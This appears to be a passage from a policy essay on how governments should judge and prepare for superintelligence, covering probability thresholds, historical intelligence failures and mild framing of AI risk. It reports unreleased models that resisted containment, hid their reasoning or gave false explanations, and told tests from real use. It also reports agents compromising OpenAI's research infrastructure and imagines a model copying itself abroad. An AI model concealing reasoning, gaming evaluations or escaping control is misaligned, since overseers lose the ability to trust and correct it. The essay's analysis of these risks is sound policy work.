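Suppose a programme costs $200 million a year and would avert 1% of a $1 trillion loss. It would save $10 billion if the disaster came, so it is worth funding when the probability of disaster exceeds 2% a year. If it would avert only 0.1% of the loss, it would save $1 billion and the threshold would rise to 20% a year. Over a decade, these annual probabilities amount to about an 18% and an 89% chance of disaster. A government could believe the 18% figure while remaining quite unsure about superintelligence, but it would have to be nearly convinced to believe the 89% figure.

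The two cases differ only in how much good the programme would do. Two officials who both put the danger at 5% a year would therefore disagree about the budget if one thought preparation would avert 1% of the loss and the other 0.1%. They would probably accuse each other of being naive or complacent about the technology. To find out what they disagree about, someone could ask the reluctant official whether a guarantee that superintelligence was coming would change the answer. If not, the dispute is about *r*. Robin Hanson raised an objection of this kind when he complained that nobody knew enough about such systems to prepare for them.

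By the same arithmetic, monitoring needs little evidence to justify it. At a probability of 2% a year, an analyst who costs $300,000 has to avert only $15 million of the trillion-dollar loss. The formula omits the value of the analyst's better estimates of *p* and *r*, because it treats preparation as a single purchase. It also omits the fear of ruin, which leads households to buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average loss. A government might reasonably accept a lower threshold for the same reason.

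### Where the formula goes wrong

A large enough loss determines the result of the calculation. If *L* is $1,000 trillion, a crude stand-in for the end of civilisation, the $200 million programme that averts 1% of the loss becomes worthwhile at a probability of one in 50,000 a year. Nobody can distinguish such a probability from one in five million. Advocates of preparing for engineered plagues, runaway nanotechnology or hostile aliens can claim the same loss, and the formula would justify all their budgets.

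A ministry that cannot pay for everything has to compare programmes by the loss averted per dollar, *prL*/*C*. If every advocate claims that civilisation is at stake, the loss *L* is the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison. The ranking then depends on how likely each danger is (*p*), how much each programme would help (*r*), and what it would cost (*C*).

A preparatory measure can also make matters worse, for example by provoking a rival to race. In that case *r* is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify the measure. Stronger evidence that superintelligence is near would then be a reason to avoid the measure.

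American counterterrorism after 2001 shows what happens when officials stop weighing probabilities. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney was told in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. In the formula, this rule replaces a *p* of 0.01 with 1 and makes every response look a hundred times more valuable than it is. A 1% chance was already enough to justify questioning the scientists. The rule changes the decision only for responses too drastic for a 1% chance to justify, and those are the ones that most need the calculation. A government that followed it and received a hundred unrelated reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, would mount a hundred full responses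 to about one real plot.

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart put the increase in domestic security spending in the decade after the September 11 attacks at more than $1 trillion. They accused officials of concentrating on worst cases, inflating what terrorists could do and adding probabilities where they should have multiplied them. Adding can produce a large total even when one of the probabilities is tiny, whereas multiplying by a tiny probability shrinks the result towards zero. In their book *Terror, Security, and Money*, they calculated that the extra spending would have to foil up to 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day, to be worth its cost.

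Their calculation is the threshold formula in reverse, and it should worry anyone who wants a large budget for superintelligence. But Mueller and Stewart could draw on decades of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, concluded that estimating the probability of danger from AGI is therefore not meaningful. That is a good objection to a precise estimate such as 7%, but a weaker one to the threshold, which only requires a judgement about whether the chance is above or below a stated figure. Similarly, people can decide whether a smoke alarm is worth $20 without knowing the precise probability of a house fire.

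### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding too much evidence has also led to failures. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the best-known American case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before the attack of December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in the harbour each warship lay. With hindsight this looks like a request for targets, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports. Wohlstetter called the clues that mattered signals and everything else noise, and argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out. When Washington sent a war warning in late November, the army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and had aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

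More information might not have helped, since it would also have contained more noise. The commanders lacked the habit of treating an air raid on Hawaii as something that might happen. In a foreword to the book, the strategist Thomas Schelling warned planners against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. Superintelligence is a very unfamiliar danger, so officials should be suspicious of their feeling that it is far-fetched, though that feeling is not evidence that the danger is real.

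In a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, that leaders' disbelief causes them more often than missing facts, and that every remedy has side effects. If an agency warns more readily, it will be wrong more often and its readers will stop paying attention. Israel faced this problem in 1973. It mobilised at considerable expense that spring, when Egypt seemed about to attack, and no attack came. In October its leaders were slower to mobilise, and Egypt and Syria caught them by surprise. Betts's argument supports preparations that would still work if the warning came late or nobody believed it.

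Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the available evidence about AI is biased. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. A good safety record may also mislead. Nine successful launches before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986 helped engineers discount the warnings about the tenth.

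Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, whereas process rules limit how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including protection for whistleblowers and a duty to document how a system can be shut down.

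They also compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. The comparison is a little unfair to many people who make such calls, and it can't show whether a particular call is wrong. Their main target, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. Both sides therefore accept that policies requiring more commitment need stronger evidence. They disagree mostly about how burdensome reporting would be and whether officials would use the search for evidence as an excuse to do nothing else.

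*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advice from nominees of over thirty countries and international organisations.

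The dilemma is real for measures that are hard to reverse, but much milder for the lower steps of preparation, because holding a useless exercise entrenches very little. The report also shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. It covered evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. This was a much smaller failure than the one Bengio and colleagues had in mind, but a planner who relied on the February report would have had no warning of it.

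### Saying how likely something is

A threshold helps only if somebody can tell the minister whether a danger exceeds it, and ordinary language conveys probability badly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a reader at the State Department had understood them to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed fixed meanings for such terms, with "probable" standing for roughly 75% and "almost certain" for roughly 93%.

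American analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out a similar scale. "Remote" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–99%. The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst with sources inside a palace might call a coup unlikely with high confidence, while one who knows only that coups are rare might call it unlikely with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put both in one sentence, because readers confuse the two.

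The scale is too coarse for the example above. A threshold of 2% a year falls inside the "remote" band, so a minister told that catastrophe is a remote possibility this year still doesn't know whether to fund the $200 million programme. It is worth funding at 4% but not at 1%. Any honest estimate for superintelligence would also come with low confidence. That is a better reason to pay for monitoring, which can raise confidence, than to do nothing, though ministers may conclude the opposite.

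They should also ask how good officials are at such judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and took the surveys as part of their courses. In most groups, more than 90% took part. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, which produced 63,130 estimates in total.

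When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each person by the average squared distance between estimate and truth, so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the value of that knowledge.

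Friedman also found that people were biased towards believing whatever claim they were asked to judge. Half of a group might estimate the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the probability that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%.

Officials' overconfidence suggests that they are too quick to dismiss what they think unlikely. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, and those they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. But officials also tend to favour whichever claim a question puts to them, so one who is asked only about superintelligence will tend to rate it too highly. An agency could check for this by asking some analysts how likely superintelligence is to exist by 2035 and others how likely it is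 not to exist by then.

Using the 12% figure to correct an estimate about superintelligence would be a mistake. Survey writers choose statements that have a fair chance of being true, while most of the catastrophes that people warn defence ministries about never happen. The surveys also recorded quick intuitions, and careful work inside an institution may produce a different error. An earlier study that Friedman cites found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. The remedy for overconfidence at least takes little time. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

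### How governments came to believe in the atomic bomb

Between 1939 and 1941, the British and American governments had to assess a weapon that nobody had built or could demonstrate. At the end of 1938, physicists had discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. If each split released neutrons that split more atoms, the process might sustain itself in a chain reaction.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain in the near future, and a powerful bomb as conceivable but much less certain. According to the letter, such a bomb might destroy a port if carried there by ship, but could well be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.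 He made the modest requests that somebody keep the government in touch with the physicists and help them find money for experiments.

Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. The committee met that month and granted $6,000 for materials. By the spring of 1940 experiments had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history. In June the physicists recommended more measurements, as well as tests on lattices of uranium and carbon, using up to a quarter of the uranium they thought a chain reaction needed. They had finished most of the measurements by the following February.

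Two refugees in Birmingham made the argument that moved governments. Earlier discussions had seemed to rule out a bomb because uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs too many neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water would not help, because each stage of the reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, and the uranium would burst its container and stop reacting before the blast could exceed that of ordinary explosives. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, pointed out that everyone had overlooked nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. If fast neutrons split it, as they expected, each stage would take about four billionths of a second, and much of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart. They calculated that a 600-gram sphere, about the size of a golf ball, could sustain the reaction.

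The memorandum also contained most of what a planner would want. Frisch and Peierls listed what to look for in Germany, including purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They warned that separation would take months even in the best circumstances, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb. They proposed squads to measure radiation after an attack. They were unsure of one quantity, the critical size, and explained that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would determine it.

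Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the paper to Henry Tizard, who advised the government on air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson form a committee, later codenamed MAUD. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* records that the two refugees could not join because they were foreigners, though Thomson made them consultants. In July 1941 the committee estimated that ten kilograms would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. In the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, the committee acknowledged that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale".

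*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, credits these plans with helping the American effort start making real progress. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, put the case to Roosevelt that October, and Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. Bush also had an American committee check the critical mass and the destructive power, partly to verify the British results, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI. In its report of 6 November, the committee advised that fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

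Einstein's letter obtained only $6,000, although he was the most famous scientist alive. Two little-known physicists who were barred from the committee achieved much more with a calculation that others could check. Their figure for the uranium needed was far too low. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But their conclusion still held, because an aircraft could carry a bomb of that size too. The war also made officials more willing to listen. Britain was under attack for much of the period, and fear of a German bomb made the work more urgent than it would have been in peacetime.

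Historians remember this case because the weapon worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such claims are true. Tizard's circle had dealt with another claim in 1935, when the Air Ministry asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a "death ray", a beam of radio waves, could disable a pilot. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, did a short calculation and found that it would need far too much power. Wilkins also noticed that aircraft might be detected by the radio waves they reflect, and Britain had working radar before the war. Both inquiries needed few resources to begin, and calculations gave officials grounds to drop the death ray and pursue the bomb.

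Frisch and Peierls could reduce their uncertainty about the atomic bomb to one number, the critical mass. Planners cannot expect this for AI, because no theory gives an equivalent number for superintelligence, and AI researchers do not agree on which measurements would show that it was near. AI is easier to study in another respect, because each new model gives some evidence about the next, whereas nobody could test an atomic bomb by exploding a tenth of one.

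The proposed remedy does not apply well to AI either. Frisch and Peierls wanted a British bomb to deter a German one, but a second superintelligence would not obviously deter one that had escaped its makers' control. Their fear about Germany also proved exaggerated, since the German army had largely given up on a bomb by 1942. Governments could likewise be right about AI technology, as the physicists were about the bomb, but overestimate the threat from a rival.

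### When companies hold the evidence

In 1940 the scientists brought their evidence to the government and asked it to keep the secret, but in 2026 the most important evidence about AI belongs to companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies about whether such models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

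Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they say about containment. The claim about capability has some public support, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back.

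Governments can learn about a model's capabilities before its public release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI, at the US government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed. The public launch followed on 9 July. This approach works only for models that a company intends to release. Mills reports that people at both companies are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If they did, a government that relied on pre-release access would not see the models that mattered most.

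Even the companies may not know what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false explanation instead. A ministry would therefore need access to the tests themselves as well as the company's summary of the results, and staff who could judge the tests' quality.

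It is unreasonable to ask an official to prove that a model is dangerous when only its developer can examine it. Drug regulators solved a similar problem by making manufacturers show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Requiring AI developers to report on their models would demand less of them than requiring proof of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers set up ways for frontier developers to report. The registration rule that Casper and colleagues propose would apply even to systems that a developer did not plan to release, so it would cover the models that previews miss.

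## Describing superintelligence in mild terms

Ministers receive evidence about AI in someone else's words. If a company told a ministry that it could not contain one of its own models, an official might summarise the news as "possible loss of control of an AI system" or as "an AI assurance issue". Both phrases would be accurate, but a minister would probably read a note about the first that evening and leave a note about the second until the next procurement meeting.

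Mild framing means describing superintelligence in terms that make it sound like an ordinary technology issue, such as calling it "an AI assurance issue." Speakers often do this to protect their credibility.

One way to describe superintelligence in mild terms is to substitute a familiar topic. An official who worries about an AI that nobody can stop might give a talk on cyber security, because that topic already has a budget and an audience. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economics, geopolitics and ethics as three especially prominent frames for AI in American policy debates. Loss of control does not fit easily into any of these frames, so someone who wants to raise it may end up talking about competition with China.

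Other speakers name the danger, then add a joke or a disclaimer to avoid being ridiculed as cranks. Officials can also rename the subject, for example by calling a committee on AGI a committee on emerging technology, so that nobody has to defend its title.

An honest statement of uncertainty can sound calm without hiding what the writer is worried about. If an analyst writes, "An AI system might escape human control by 2035. We think this unlikely, and our evidence is poor," the reader knows which event the analyst means, how likely the analyst thinks it is and how far to trust the estimate. After the talk on cyber security, the audience does not know that the speaker was worried about something else. After a joke about killer robots, the audience cannot tell how much of the warning the speaker meant. People who see only a committee's new title may never learn what the committee is for.

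John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, set a good example of admitting uncertainty when he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but he conceded that "this view may reflect a failure of imagination on my part" and recommended prudent steps against the worst case anyway. Soares reprints the endorsement in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

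Readers can rarely tell from a text why its authors chose mild words. The choice can be sincere, as when someone talks about cyber security because they think superintelligence is centuries away. Official documents therefore show how governments describe the subject, but not necessarily what their authors privately believe.

### A memorandum about tools

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, comes close to substitution. It begins by predicting that AI will be "among the most transformative technologies" in the history of American national security. It then lists the benefits for armed forces that adopt AI properly, such as protecting soldiers and keeping the country ahead of its rivals. Its four "pillars" are adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial products, assuring that they work, and holding commanders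 accountable for their use. The White House's summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), describes the aim as putting AI "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". The published memorandum mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

The definitions show what kind of trouble the drafters had in mind. "AI incident response" means preparing for and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage". An AI agent that copied itself out of a government network and hid might show no drop in performance. An agency could still call the escape a technical malfunction, which the definition also covers, but the wording fits a system that breaks down or is attacked much better than one that escapes. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The White House requires it of the systems that agencies adopt, which would not include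 a model that escaped from a company's laboratory.

The strictest language on control is about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The rule is a sensible guard against a supplier switching off a tool in the middle of a battle. But if the tool itself became the danger, its developer might be the first to notice and the best placed to stop it, and would need the government's permission to act. An agency could grant that permission in minutes if it had decided beforehand who may do so, but the memorandum does not require anyone to make that decision.

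Parts of it would still help with superintelligence. The White House ordered agencies to work with AI companies to protect their models from theft, to put more effort into intelligence on foreign AI, and to set up a reserve of outside experts. It also prioritized research on making AI steerable and controllable. If the main danger is that a rival will put AGI to use faster, as Mitre's reading of military history suggests, then rapid adoption is a good plan.

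The White House also promised a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September. The annex may discuss superintelligence at length, but people without a security clearance cannot know. The published text is therefore evidence only of what the White House wanted companies, allies and the public to read.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials kept to the memorandum's subjects. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, considered how a government can trust AI that it cannot build for itself, and who should set the limits on its use. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, found more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy and wondered whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. Neither discussed systems more capable than the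 people overseeing them. They can't fairly be blamed for this, since their task was to assess the memorandum, but it shows how a document's vocabulary can limit the debate about it.

### MI5 and the Hollywood disclaimer

Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, was more direct about loss of control. His annual speech in October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), was mostly about terrorists and hostile states, but near the end he raised AI as "one last risk I can't ignore". After describing how terrorists, foreign governments and MI5 itself use the technology, he said the service also had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

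McCallum then hedged, mentioning the risk of hype and scare-mongering, promising to choose words carefully, and claiming to be a technology optimist on the whole. He said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios," and went on to call it reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

Some of this mild language reflects honest uncertainty. McCallum refused to forecast and so treated loss of control as a possibility to plan for, which is all the argument for planning requires. But the phrase "Hollywood movie scenarios" is ambiguous, because films differ. *The Terminator* has a robot assassin that travels through time. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew when it learns that they may disconnect it, which is uncomfortably close to the danger Bengio described to the Aspen Strategy Group. A listener cannot tell whether McCallum was setting aside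 both stories or only the time travel.

Reuters still reported the warning in the opening sentence of its story on the speech, together with the disclaimer (Holden, 2025). But the next sentence was about "Terminator", so readers came to killer robots before most of what McCallum had said.

McCallum ended the passage on AI with "We're on the case." On the scale of preparation used here, the speech counts as a mention and hints at monitoring. He did not identify a team, an exercise or a plan. Intelligence services have good reasons to keep such things secret, but he would have revealed little by saying that a small team worked on the subject full time.

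### The committee that lost its title

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress enacted a version of the bill that December as part of the annual defence act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025), with the committee by then called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

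Congress gave the committee a milder title than the bill had, but changed its duties much less. The duties mention AGI four times in the enacted text, compared with six in the bill. Congress also strengthened the instruction to think about control by adding work that Rounds had left out, including a policy on reducing risk and an assessment of whether people could override the AI. The wider scope may also be an improvement, because the committee must consider any system more advanced than those that exist, whether or not anyone calls it AGI, and some dangerous systems may not fit that label.

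Congress also deleted the definition of AGI, which probably matters more than the title. Rounds had defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Journalists writing about the final law had to find their own definitions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. DefenseScoop (2025) borrowed IBM's description of AGI as AI that can match or exceed people at any task.

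A system that could replace nearly every Pentagon analyst but not write a decent joke would pass Lawfare's test and fail IBM's. An official who would rather not discuss AGI could use IBM's definition and truthfully report every year that nobody had built AGI.

### When everything is "Super Intelligence"

The opposite problem arises when officials use a strong term for all AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the idea to Trump's United Nations speech about a week earlier, in which he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then held an online poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 voters preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

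The order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to whatever American law already defines as AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it includes a program that recommends films. NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from the same section of the law, so the White House could reissue that memorandum as "Super Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise" without changing any of the duties it imposes.

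Giella (2026) collected examples in the *Newsweek* article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The State Department now calls an agreement on AI supply chains its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", though half of the dozen projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. A task force under the director of national intelligence also has the new label.

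This makes the government harder to question. Suppose a senator asks whether the Pentagon has a plan for superintelligence. Before September, an official without one would have had to say no or change the subject. Now that official can truthfully answer that the department has dozens of Super Intelligence plans.

Some politicians have resisted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve the new term for models that had reached or were close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition, and a narrow one might restore the word's old meaning. Until then, American planners who mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would do well to write that out in full.

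### Why an official might choose mild words

An adviser who raises human extinction at a first meeting may not be given a second. Leticia García Martínez briefed British politicians for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentary staffer who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" To someone with that view, an adviser who talks about superintelligence seems gullible, while one who talks about fraud or cyberattacks can at least keep the conversation going.

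Officials also fear crying wolf. Betts argued that an intelligence agency that warns too readily will lose its readers. But how much credibility an agency risks depends on what it says. If it announces that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 and it doesn't, ministers will trust the agency less. If it says there is a one in ten chance and asks for a two-day exercise, the same outcome is very little evidence that the agency was wrong. So the fear of crying wolf is a good reason to avoid confident predictions, but not to avoid the subject altogether.

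The best argument for using mild terms is that people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reason for it. If a sceptical finance official will pay to repair vulnerable networks because of today's criminals, bringing up superintelligence could only put the funding at risk. Many officials also sincerely believe that terrorists with AI are a more urgent problem than AI acting alone, so they are not softening their message when they talk about terrorists.

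### What mild words cost

Agreement on measures stops being enough when superintelligence calls for something that the familiar topic does not.

| If officials call the problem | They will probably plan | They may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Faster purchasing and more training | How to keep working after switching off an AI system that every unit relies on |
| Cyber security | Repairs and better detection of intruders | An intruder with no government behind it to threaten or bargain with |
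| Competition | Protection of secrets and a longer lead over rivals | An accident in the country's own leading laboratory |

Suppose a company reports in 2029 that one of its models has copied itself onto rented computers in four countries. A ministry that had planned for cyberattacks would have the skilled people needed to trace the copies. But its plan would probably begin with identifying which hostile state was responsible, even though none was. Nobody would have decided who should call the other three governments or what to ask them to switch off.

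Mild words can also mislead the people who use them. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Many of those who stayed silent had decided that it was steam or some other harmless vapour. Something similar could happen in a ministry if officials who are privately worried read calm documents, conclude that their colleagues are not worried, and write more calm documents.

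Soares describes a dinner at which guests who were concerned about AI brought up the risk of terrorists using it. An elected official replied with a much worse fear, that AI might improve itself into a superintelligence within three years and wipe out humanity. The guests had chosen a mild topic for the official's benefit, underestimating how alarmed the official already was.

Soares thinks people who are concerned about superintelligence should say so. When speakers argue for a point they consider secondary, the argument sounds slightly off, and listeners notice and trust them less. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop a company from building superintelligence, and there may not be enough time to spend several years leading officials from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares's essay for the Machine Intelligence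 Research Institute (MIRI), adds that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so people who sound ashamed of their concern teach others to treat it as shameful.

The point about remedies is the most persuasive because it holds for any audience. The point about honesty applies only to speakers who are hiding something. Soares believes that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence the way they are now trying to. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should say 5%, because borrowing Soares's certainty would mislead a minister as much as changing the subject would. Soares's evidence that plain speech works also comes mostly from conversations that went well, with officials who were willing to have them.

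### What happened when campaigners spoke plainly

By ControlAI's count, García Martínez briefed more than 70 politicians from several parties between late 2024 and the middle of May 2025. Slightly over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most had little experience of AI beyond using a chatbot for simple tasks. One in three of those briefed publicly supported ControlAI's proposed statement, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. Before the campaign began, people had told ControlAI that politicians would never support such a strongly worded statement.

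García Martínez had reason to count signatures instead of compliments, because politicians are often polite about meetings they didn't find useful.

The briefings were plain but tactful. García Martínez found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?", which a young organisation has little authority to answer. It worked better to show the politician a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then the list of signatories, including Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. ControlAI's own statement also begins by reporting what those people said, which a politician can endorse without claiming to know whether they are right. It then asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".

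Later figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer called lgonza and a co-author. They report that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Among those who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. The evaluation is not independent, because its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was co-founded by some of ControlAI's staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and was able to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this, and recommend giving ControlAI more money.

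A comparison with eight other British campaigns suggests that ControlAI recruits quickly. It won over parliamentarians at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year, with a sympathetic press and a majority of the public already on its side. The comparison cannot show that plain wording is the reason for ControlAI's speed, because none of the other campaigns made ControlAI's case in milder terms.

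To test the wording, ControlAI would have needed to give a second group of similar politicians the same briefing without mentioning superintelligence, but its figures include no such group. They also cover only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and García Martínez at first looked for those with a known interest in AI. The increase from a third to nearly half might have come from a better presentation, a year of startling news about AI, or the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names on the list. But some politicians did sign, so the prediction that none would was wrong.

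Planners might not respond in the same way, because an official who takes superintelligence seriously has to find staff for it, while a backbench politician who signs a statement risks some teasing. ControlAI mostly met people without executive responsibilities. According to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

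The campaign has nevertheless produced one proposal that would be familiar to security planners. In March 2026 the Labour politician Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and would require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. Eleven members from three parties co-sponsored it, and the Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote in May.

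### Testing the words on officials

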